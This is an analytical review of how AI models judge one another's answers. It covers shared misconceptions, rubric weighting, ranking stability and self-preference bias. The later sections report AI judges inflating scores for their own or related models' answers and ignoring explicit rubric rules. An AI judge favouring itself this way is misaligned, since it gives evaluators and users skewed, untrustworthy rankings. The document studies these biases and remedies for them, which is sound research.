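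Errors that most models share do the most damage to a model that avoids them. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and almost every model makes the same mistake on ten of them. The best model answers 90 correctly, including those ten. Its closest rival answers 85 correctly but makes the common mistake on those ten. If the judges also make that mistake and otherwise mark accurately, they credit the best model with 80 correct answers and the rival with 95.

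A high correlation with accuracy doesn't rule this out. If the example also included ten weaker models that treat the falsehood as true, with scores evenly spaced from 20 to 65 correct answers, the correlation between the judges' marks and true accuracy would be 0.97. That is higher than either figure for Agents-as-Peers, even though the top two models are in the wrong order. The correlation is high mainly because the judges easily tell the weaker models from the top two. A test against labelled answers can therefore show that peer judging separates strong models from weak ones without revealing that it fails to identify the strongest.

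TruthfulQA is a better test of this objection than most, because its questions target falsehoods that many people believe and that models may have learned from them. A cohort that shared those misconceptions would have given them high scores, and the correlation of 0.904 suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the models may have learned its answers during training. Margalit and colleagues warn that such familiarity could inflate the result. The models may also share misconceptions that no test covers yet.

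The tests against labels also cover the questions where peer judging is least necessary, because an evaluator can use the answer key instead. Peer scores are most useful for essays, advice and research, which have no key, and so far the direct evidence on such answers from Agents-as-Peers is one person's ratings. Judges that recognise a wrong sum may also recognise a bad argument, so the results on mathematics problems could plausibly extend to open questions, but the published results don't establish this.

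Some designers try to reduce the risk by changing who judges. *K-Bench* (2026), in which two of the three judges are also contestants, recommends leaving contestants off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them. LivingArena already uses only judges that aren't contestants. Excluding contestants removes the conflict of interest, but the remaining judges can share the contestants' misconceptions, as Kohli's results suggest.

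*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) changes what the judges do. Instead of asking a judge whether an answer is good, it measures how much the answer helps the judge predict what other models said. Answer s earns

log P(answer t, given answer s) − log P(answer t)

for each other answer t, where P is the probability that the judge assigns. The method is called peer prediction, and it needs no answer key. An answer that sounds persuasive but tells the judge nothing about the other answers earns nothing. However, a popular mistake can be very informative about what other models said, so peer prediction doesn't by itself protect the one model that gets the question right.

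## Do AI judges weight criteria differently, and does that reorder the models?

The judges in Agents-as-Peers often scored the same answer differently, although they all followed one rubric. Researchers can't tell from overall scores whether judges disagreed about how well the answer met each criterion or about how much each criterion should count. They therefore also ask each judge to score every criterion, and compare those scores with the judge's overall verdict.

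### Estimating a judge's weights

The usual tool is regression, which finds the weights that best predict a judge's overall verdicts from its own marks:

overall score = constant + β₁ × (mark on criterion 1) + β₂ × (mark on criterion 2) + … + error.

Suppose a judge scores three models on accuracy and clarity, giving A 8 and 8, B 10 and 4, and C 4 and 10. If its overall scores are 8, 8.8 and 5.2, the only weights that fit are 80% on accuracy and 20% on clarity. With hundreds of answers, the fit is never perfect. R² measures how good it is, as the share of the variation in the overall scores that the fitted weights account for.

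The method works when there are definite weights to find. *Autorubric* (2026) applied it to marks that teaching assistants had given students on four exam questions. For three questions, R² was at least 0.985, and the estimated weights were close to the intended 1 or 2 points per criterion. For the fourth, R² was only 0.542, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any of the criteria. A low R² can therefore mean that the grader gave some marks without recording which criteria were met.

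Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used regression to estimate how much weight AI judges gave each criterion on Arena-Hard Auto, a public benchmark of 500 difficult questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The table shows how much of the variation in the overall verdicts the five criteria left unexplained, even when the regression allowed for interactions between them.

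| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges don't apply their rubrics as instructed. That is probably true of the worst cases, but the figures overstate the problem. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the task, so a judge that obeyed would have varied its weights between questions, and one fixed set of weights would fit its judgments badly. Missing data may also have added noise. In the runs without reasoning, the software failed to extract 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's marks, and the researchers entered "no preference" for those. All four judges are also old models.

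After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings of the models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings. They take this as a sign that the ratings hide uncertainty. But averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the chance variation anyway, and the regression used six coefficients to fit what appear to be only about a dozen models.

### Why correlated criteria get in the way

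In the same study, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. An answer that beat its rival on style nearly always beat it on correctness too, so it is hard to tell which of the two the verdict depended on. If the marks for accuracy and clarity were always equal, weights of 80% and 20% would predict the same verdicts as weights of 20% and 80%.

Short of that extreme, the estimates become imprecise. If two criteria have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.93 this factor is 7.4, so a researcher would need about seven times as many verdicts for the same precision.

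Good answers tend to be good in several ways, so some of the correlation between criteria is real. Some may come from a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every score. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time. When Feuer and colleagues tried that, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

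*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier study that Feuer also led, is often cited as evidence that judges put style first. It used the same five criteria and found that models' style scores correlated perfectly with their overall scores, while conciseness correlated only weakly. Safety scores were nearly identical for most models. The study concluded that judges implicitly reweight the stated criteria towards style and completeness. This is plausible, but the correlations don't measure how heavily judges weight each criterion. A halo effect would also make style track the overall score, and a criterion on which all the models score alike can't correlate with the overall score, however heavily the judge weights it.

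Correlated criteria help if the goal is only to rank the models. When each model gets nearly the same mark on every criterion, its overall score barely depends on the weights, so errors in estimating them matter less.

### Do the fitted weights differ between judges?

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. They then fitted a set of weights to each judge's overall choices. They left two judges out of the main comparison because the order of the answers strongly affected how those two judged the attributes.

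Among the other 19 judges, the fitted weights of any two had an average correlation of 0.61. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, estimation error would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94. Cao and colleagues also got much the same weights for each judge when they fitted them on separate halves of the data. The differences in weights therefore reflect real differences in the judges' verdicts. For example, Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, and Gemma-3-27B put more on empathy than on correctness.

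These differences could arise because the judges weight the attributes differently or because they perceive them differently. To test this, Cao and colleagues refitted every judge's weights using the majority's view of each attribute. The average correlation was then 0.58, so the differences remained. This is good evidence for different weighting, but it doesn't fully isolate the weights. If a judge often misses factual errors, its verdicts won't closely follow the majority's marks for correctness, and the regression will give correctness a low weight even if the verdicts depend on nothing else.

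When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed in 85.9% of comparisons about which answer had more of a given attribute. But this figure covers only the roughly 22% of comparisons in which both judges gave the same reply when the answers were swapped. Without that filter, judges agreed about attributes (76.5%) no more often than about winners (76.7%). Even with the filter, agreement across all 21 judges was much lower on two attributes that ought to count heavily, the correctness of the final answer (66.0%) and factual accuracy (64.2%).

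In another test, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's choices from its own marks but with Qwen3.5-27B's weights. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.9%. Replacing the marks instead of the weights lowered it to 73.9%. They warn that the two replacements aren't of comparable size, so the drops can't show how much of the judges' disagreement comes from each source. Still, the small first drop means that quite different weights can lead to mostly the same verdicts.

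### Giving judges the marks

Telling the judges the marks isolates weighting more cleanly. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six open-weight models the exact result of each comparison on five criteria, without the answers. Judges were to pick a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, they had to say that the rubric didn't decide between them. The instructions banned majority voting and invented weights.

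With reasoning switched off, all six judges followed the rule perfectly when one answer was at least as good on every criterion. When the criteria conflicted, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases, depending on the judge. Many of these choices changed when the two answers swapped places. All 577 that stayed the same favored the answer that was ahead on more criteria.

The judges therefore differed greatly in how often they broke the rule, but their stable choices all fit equal weights for every criterion. This is weak evidence of how they would weigh accuracy against clarity in real answers, since they saw only which side was ahead on each criterion, and counting criteria is a natural default. Breaking the rule seems to be a limitation of models that answer without reasoning. In a similar test of three models with reasoning switched on, Pan and colleagues found only 2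 violations in 9,720 judgments.

But reasoning can't supply a weight that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, 200 pairs of real texts with conflicting criteria, each in both orders. When the prompt didn't say how to trade off the criteria, the model still chose a winner in 176 of 400 trials. In 153 of those, its own marks matched the verified marks, so misreading can't explain the choice. In 119 of the 176, it never stated its trade-off. When the prompt gave the strict rule, the model never chose a winner.

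The same rule did not produce agreement on more open-ended material. Four reasoning models judged 23 pairs of answers on which four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted. The models picked a winner in 36% to 86% of their usable verdicts. Each of those verdicts followed correctly from the model's own marks, which differed from the people's. So judges can disagree substantially even when they apply the same weighting rule without error.

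### Changing the rubric or the judge

Most other studies do not separate reading from weighting, but they can still show which parts of the set-up affect the scores most. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in security reports on invented cloud systems and had AI judges apply checklists to them. A report had to pass every check. With six hand-written checks per system, 95.8% of the correct reports passed. With twelve checks written by a model, only 4.2% passed, mostly because the checks required things the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge moved these figures by only a few percentage points, although all three judges were Claude models.

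When a report must pass every check, small faults in the rubric add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct reports will pass all ten. Asgari and colleagues raised the pass rate on a similar model-written checklist from 5.6% to 69.4% by allowing one failed check, without changing the judge's answers.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, seem to contradict this. They varied the prompt, the rating scale and the judge, using ten models, and found that the choice of judge caused the most variation. But their judges had no list of separate requirements, and only gave a single rating for sentiment or toxicity or said whether an answer was correct. The choice of judge probably matters more when the rubric leaves more to decide. Asgari and colleagues saw this effect when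 they replaced the checklist with a general scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that scored 5. One judge then passed 12.5% of the correct reports, another 56.2% and the third 79.2%.

Including a criterion in a rubric doesn't guarantee that it will affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, so a judge that followed them should always have reversed its verdict. The judge did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures. Naming criteria doesn't reliably set their weights either. When Cao and colleagues told four judges which six attributes to use, the fitted weights moved towards the target for three judges and away from it for the fourth.

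Benchmark designers often test a ranking by changing only the judge and keeping the same rubric and answers. Three benchmarks report how well their judges agreed on single items and on the ranking: *Omni-Workspace* (2026), which tests assistants on office tasks; *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors on students with challenging behaviour; and *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer help that nobody asked for. They measure agreement on single items with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

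| Benchmark | Kappa between judges, single items | Spearman correlation between judges' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| *Omni-Workspace* | 0.87–0.91 | 0.990–0.996 |
| *TutorCaseBench* | 0.76–0.77 | 0.96–0.97 |
| *ProactBench* | 0.35–0.46 | 0.64–0.89 |

In each case the judges agreed more about the ranking than about individual items, because many of their differences cancel out over a whole test. Changing the judge still moved some models in all three rankings. The rankings differed most in *ProactBench*, where one judge reordered the models in the middle but kept the same model first.

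Judges disagree more about the level of the scores than about the order of the models. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, found that two alternative judges were more lenient than the original one by a roughly constant amount, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following instructions, the average pass rate for the same answers was 68.1% under the most lenient judge and 61.2% under the strictest. That 6.9-point gap is much larger than the 1.8 points between two successive Claude Sonnet models. If the lenient judge scored one of those models and the strict judge scored the other, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the judges.

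These tests are weaker evidence about weights than they look. In *Omni-Workspace*, judges only decide whether each criterion is met, and a fixed formula combines their verdicts. They can't weight the criteria, so the high correlation shows only that they read the answers alike. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), such systems typically count every criterion equally, so whoever writes the rubric sets the weights by choosing how many checks to include for each quality. Three checks on clarity and one on accuracy would give clarity 75% of the weight, perhaps unintentionally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) suggests having a model compare the criteria two at a time and deriving the weights from its replies, ignoring any preference that changes when the order of the two criteria is reversed. This makes the weights explicit, but they still depend on a model's judgment.

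None of these studies reports whether the models change places when several judges each apply their own weights to the same marks. We have to work out from the marks whether different weights could reorder the models.

### When do different weights change the order?

Suppose model P is ahead of model Q. For each criterion k, let dₖ be P's mark minus Q's. If the weights wₖ add up to 1, P's lead is

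M = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

If P is at least as good as Q on every criterion, P never falls behind Q, however the judges weight the criteria, because weights can't be negative.

Otherwise the order may depend on the weights. Moving an amount t of weight from one criterion to another changes P's lead by t times the difference between the two values of d. The lead shrinks fastest when the weight moves from P's best criterion relative to Q to its worst. The order can therefore flip once

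t > M / (largest d − smallest d).

Model A scores 8 for both accuracy and clarity, which puts it 2 marks behind B on accuracy and 4 ahead on clarity. At equal weights A leads by 1 and the spread of the differences is 6, so the threshold is 1/6. B overtakes A once more than a sixth of the total weight moves to accuracy, taking the accuracy weight above two-thirds. A weight of exactly two-thirds is the two-to-one ratio at which B drew level with A earlier.

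With more than two criteria, the threshold is the smallest total shift that could flip the order. A shift in another direction may have to be larger, or may increase the lead. The formula also assumes that all criteria use the same scale.

*StoreBench*'s published averages show that the shift in weight needed to swap two models can vary widely within one table. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are only 0.014 apart, so moving about 0.11 of the weight from business results to reliability swaps them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.032, but moving 0.2 of the weight reduces that lead by only 0.004. Swapping them would take a shift of about 1.6, which is more than the total weight. These two models have similar strengths, so the change in weights raises both their scores by nearly the same amount.

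Pan and colleagues also analysed 30,425 human comparisons of AI models on four criteria, which were task performance, communication, interaction and trust. In 78% of them, one side was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so weights couldn't have changed the winner. Restricting each criterion's weight to between 20% and 40% settled only another 2.5% of the comparisons. Criteria may conflict more often than this suggests, because people may favour the side they like on every criterion.

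Several benchmark designers have recomputed their rankings with other weights. These studies do isolate weights, since the marks stay the same, but the weights are the designers' choices and not the judges':

- *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use financial tools, has nine measures. After dropping any one of them, Kendall's tau with the published ranking was at least 0.974, and the top three models stayed the same.
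- *Skill-Use* (2026) tests whether agents follow written instructions called skills. It varied the weight on its main component from 0.25 to 0.75 and found the ranking stable.
- *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models adjust their tone to the prompt, reports a tau of at least 0.79. The top four and bottom two were always the same models, but some in the middle swapped places.
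- *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ranked four judges under 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first almost every time because it had the best result on all three measures.

*BenchScope* (2026) is the main exception. It ranked 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks and then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 12% of the draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when they varied widely. Both parts of the threshold help to explain this. With thousands of models, the runner-up is likely to be very close, so the lead is small. The leader under equal weights was also only 441st in mathematics, so some rivals were far ahead of it there. In a table of ten well-separated models, a change of weights is much less likely to change the leader.

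BenchScope also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights did. Leaving out a criterion amounts to giving it a weight of zero, which is likely a bigger change than most disagreements between judges would produce.

### One judge among twelve

If twelve judges work from the same marks, averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights, as Anderson and colleagues' result implies. If one judge moves some of its weight from clarity to accuracy, the average weights shift by only a twelfth as much.

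For B to overtake A, the average weight on accuracy has to rise by more than 1/6. If eleven of twelve judges weight accuracy and clarity equally, the twelfth would have to shift more than twice its total weight from clarity to accuracy. It has only half its weight on clarity to start with, so one unusual judge can't reorder A and B. Even on a panel of three, a judge that put all its weight on accuracy would only bring them level.

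The same logic applies if all the judges vary at random. Suppose the weights they give accuracy are normally distributed, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A single judge would then put B ahead of A about 20% of the time, but the average of twelve independent judges would do so about 0.2% of the time.

Averaging doesn't help when judges all shift their weights in the same direction. If all twelve move a sixth of the weight to accuracy, the average moves by the same amount. Even partly correlated deviations remove much of the benefit of averaging. Suppose each judge's weight still varies by 20 points, but any two judges' deviations have a correlation of 0.5. A panel of twelve then has about a 13% chance of putting B ahead, and an unlimited number of judges would lower that only to about 12%.

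The evidence suggests that judges partly share their leanings. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that all its judges emphasized style and completeness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. This gap could come from differences in reading as much as in weighting. Either way, a second judge from the same family adds less independent opinion than the size of the panel implies.

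Whether a shared leaning is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants. Few people would object if all the judges put correctness first, but if they all reward a confident style, the panel will produce a very stable ranking by the wrong standard. Adding more judges can't reveal this problem, but it can be found by comparing the judges' weights with those the evaluator or the intended users would choose.

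### Reruns and rewordings

In DEA, A's weights were uncertain for a different reason. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, any accuracy weight from one-third to two-thirds gave A a perfect score, and the software returned one of them. These limits are exactly at the flip threshold, one-sixth on either side of equal weights, because A keeps its perfect score only as long as no other model overtakes it. A kept first place under its own weights whichever ones the software returned, but the choice decided whether B or C came second in the cross-efficiency ranking.

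In AI judging, the nearest counterpart to A's multiple sets of optimal weights is the difference between runs, or between two rubric wordings that mean the same thing. The evaluator has no reason to prefer one run or wording to another, just as the analyst had no reason to prefer one set of weights.

Judgments commonly change between runs, but the changes often cancel out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 13.6% of outcomes changed on average when the judge repeated its work, and warned that this could reverse the order of models less than 10 points apart on a 100-question test. That overstates the risk if the changes go equally often in both directions, because they would then typically shift a model's total by about 4 points (√13.6 ≈ 3.7). *Skill-Use* scored the same material three times, and although single scores varied a good deal, the only models that changed places were within 0.01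 of each other.

Rewordings can have larger effects because they may push every answer's score in the same direction. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gave the same judge a rubric in its original form, with the criteria in reverse order, and reworded. Methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to give noticeably different scores across these versions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that changing the order of the scoring options could change the ranking, including which model came first, even when the scores' average correlation with human scores stayed about the same.

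A judge that gives the same verdicts every time can still have this problem. An analyst who reruns the simplex method on the same data will usually get the same weights for A, even though many other weights are equally good. Likewise, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two widely used judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable (reliability above 0.95) but depended heavily on the order of the answers, which repeating the same prompt would not reveal.

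DEA defines exactly which weights are equally good, so an analyst can compute ranking ranges that cover all of them. An evaluator can't do the same for a rubric, because nobody can list every fair wording. The evaluator can try ten wordings and report the best and worst place each model takes, but an eleventh might widen the range. A new wording may also change both how the judge weights the criteria and how it reads the answers, whereas new DEA weights don't change the marks.

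## What does self-preference do to the ranking?

In cross-efficiency, a unit's self-appraisal is the highest score it gets, because the analyst chooses the weights that maximize it. When an AI judge gives its own answer the top mark, it may have overrated the answer, or the answer may be the best one. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own, so only the undeserved part of a high self-appraisal counts as self-preference. To measure that part, researchers need an independent estimate of the answer's quality.

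Early studies of self-preference often lacked an answer key. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, for example, used summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They reported that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Later researchers have found several ways to work around the lack of an answer key.

### When one answer is right and the other is wrong

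The cleanest test of self-preference uses questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. To separate deserved from undeserved preference, they looked at questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

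When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, preferred its own answer, it was usually right to do so. In mathematics, the answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time when the model chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. If it is right on 96 of 100 such questions, and chooses its own answer on all 96 and on three or four of the others, about 97% of those choices are correct. It would then overrate itself by only three or four answers in 100, even though it misses most of its own mistakes.

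Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether the 86% measures self-preference at all. A model that got a question wrong is less able to judge answers to it, whoever wrote them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and kept the better answer it was compared with. If the judge favours the substitute just as much, its preference doesn't depend on having written the answer itself.

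Most of the effect disappeared. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers in mathematics a 54.1% chance of winning, only 20.0 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own a 30.6% chance, 5.1 points less than it gave the substitutes. Across their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. When they repeated the 2024 test on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

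The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitutes. Counting these as 100% lowers the average to about 85%. More importantly, the average hides differences between judges. Qwen2.5-72B kept 31% to 40% of its measured self-preference on the three kinds of task, although the figure for mathematics comes from only 20 questions. Evaluators usually want strong models as judges, so the average may overstate the reduction they would see.

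The part that disappeared is still a problem for the ranking, because a judge that can't spot wrong answers to hard questions gives undeserved credit to every model that gets them wrong. Leaving out self-appraisals doesn't correct this.

### The same answer before different judges

Essays and advice have no answer key, but researchers can still measure self-preference by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank one another's answers to doctors' questions, as well as their own. For each answer, they subtracted the place given by the model that wrote it from the average place given by the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the others did. Even models whose answers ranked among the weakest did this. The gap was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

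Ansari and colleagues also define a version for scores, which is the author's score for its own work minus the average of the other judges' scores. This is the numerator of Doyle and Green's maverick index, and in cross-efficiency it can never be negative. For model B in the original cohort of three, it is 1 − 0.6375, or about 0.36. The gap arises because B's weights count only the one thing B is best at, not because anyone has misread B's marks.

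An AI judge could get a positive result in the same way. If training leads a model both to write thorough answers and to reward thoroughness, it will rate its own answers higher than the panel does on average, without misreading them. The 1.22 places are therefore evidence that authors and other judges disagree, but not that the other judges are right.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold answer quality fixed. Two outside models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions. Yang and colleagues kept only pairs of answers with scores within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale, and counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a designated answer from pairs written by other models.

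LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Six of the eight that favoured themselves could also pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large, so skill at judging doesn't guarantee neutrality. Yang and colleagues call these judges "Machiavellian".

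The baseline as they define it can't also remove a judge's general taste in style, although they say it does. It counts every pair twice, with each answer designated once, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. It corrects for judges that change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes, but a judge that prefers bullet points and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

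Human ratings provide a more independent standard. In Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), *Play Favorites*, trained annotators rated 5,364 answers from nine models, which also judged one another. The analysis then fitted each judge's scores with a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = severity + sensitivity × human score + self-bonus + family bonus + error.

The self-bonus applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bonus only when a related model did. A judge's leniency shows up as a high severity term rather than a self-bonus, and the human score accounts for the quality of a model's answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bonuses, while Llama 3 8B had a negative one.

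This method treats the human score as the truth, so the self-bonus can still include differences in style preference between people and the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, partly corrects for this by also subtracting the extra preference that six unrelated judges show for the same model, which cancels out any taste that all AI judges share. The remaining self-preference was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

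### Do checklists and reasoning help?

A strict checklist leaves a judge less room for taste. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge one another against yes-or-no criteria. On two of the three benchmarks, a program could check every verdict. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and the criteria in LiveCodeBench are whether code passes particular tests. For criteria that an answer had in fact failed, Pombal and colleagues divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

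On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two of them clearly. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. Better models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch, so Pombal and colleagues also compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio then fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands, and to zero in the easiest.

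A high ratio can have little effect on the ranking, because the change in a model's average depends on the number of undeserved points. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the programming tests, so its ratio there compares small error rates. On the third test, HealthBench, which covers medical advice, GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, had a ratio of only 1.16 but gave itself 10.9 extra points. HealthBench has no answer key, so these figures are relative to the majority verdict of five large judges from different families.

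Checklists led to less self-preference than asking judges which of two answers was better, and about as much as asking for a single score. A majority vote of five judges also helped, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's answers on LiveCodeBench from 20 to about 4. Leaving out criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced self-preference further, but it risks dropping the criteria that are hardest to judge and perhaps most important.

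Yang and colleagues tested a related remedy, in which the judge picks the better answer on each of five criteria and the majority decides. This is meant to stop a familiar style from settling the whole verdict at once. Across four models that had favoured themselves, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average fall for the other three was roughly 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall average was calculated.

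The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter comparison, found that the effect was inconsistent and that Qwen models sometimes became more self-preferring. In the IFEval test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% with reasoning, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6, because its mistakes fell less for its own answers than for other models'. Reasoning is worth using for accuracy, but evaluators shouldn't count on it to make a judge neutral.

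### Hiding the author's name

Researchers can also change what the judge is told about authorship. In Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so the judges had no familiar phrasing to react to. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source half the time, against 10% by chance.

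When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores. After the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge severity, the average self-bonus was 0.003 points. This average excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores. A separate analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

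Labels had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues told judges that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", whether or not this was true. Judges gave sets labelled as their own an average of about 4.9 and sets labelled as another model's about 4.5, and the true source made almost no difference.

Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, found that showing judges the name of the model that wrote each answer reduced self-preference by 0.09 places. The results probably differ because the label "your own" directly identifies the judge's answer, while a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge knows that the name is its own. Either way, hiding authorship is easy and removes one possible source of bias.

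It doesn't remove them all, because a judge can still react to familiar text. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges to guess whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the 2024 finding about recognition, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a judge might claim an answer as its own because it rates the answer highly.

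### How much does a self-appraisal move the average?

In full judging with n models, a model's self-appraisal is one of the n scores in its average. If a model gives itself s undeserved points, its average rises by s/n. With twelve models and a self-bonus of 1.2 points each, every average rises by 0.1 and the order stays the same. But if one model gives itself 1.2 extra points and another takes 0.6 off its own score, the first gains 0.15 points on the second, which could reverse a close result.

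Self-preference is unequal in practice, as the differences between Yang and colleagues' judges show, but a large panel dilutes even extreme differences. LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 54 percentage points apart in how far they favoured themselves. If that gap held on every comparison, it would separate their average win rates by about 2.7 points in a panel of 20 judges. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a typical self-bonus was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Either model could therefore put itself ahead if it were the only judge, but on the study's panel of nine the same bonus adds only about 0.002.

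Leaving out self-appraisals removes this direct effect. But if the judges rank the answers instead of scoring them, an indirect effect remains. A judge that moves its own answer from fourth place to first pushes three rivals down a place each, and deleting the judge's rank for itself doesn't move them back up. Only rivals that would have placed above the judge's own answer can lose places this way, so the effect hurts stronger models. The evaluator can avoid this by removing the judge's own answer from its list and renumbering the rest.

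### Relatives on the panel

Excluding self-appraisals is not enough if other judges share the model's preferences. Suppose each judge gives f extra points to every member of its own family, including itself. Each member of a family with m judges on a panel of n then gains mf/n points in its average score. With twelve judges and a bonus of 0.6 points, each model in a family of four gains 0.2, while a model with no relatives gains 0.05. Equal favouritism no longer cancels out, because some companies enter more models than others.

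Shared weights can have the same effect without any misreading. If we add two exact copies of B to the earlier example of models A, B and C, with A's weights held equal, three of the five sets of weights count only accuracy.

| Scores that count | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| All except each model's own | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.519 |
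| None from the same family | 0.800 | 0.638 | 0.519 |

B leads A when all scores are included. B still leads if we drop only the score each model gives itself, because B's two copies still give it full marks. If we drop every judgment from within the family, A leads by a wide margin.

Models in a real family are not exact copies of one another, so we need to know how much related judges favour each other's answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, on 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, because its family's answers came from a model of a different size.

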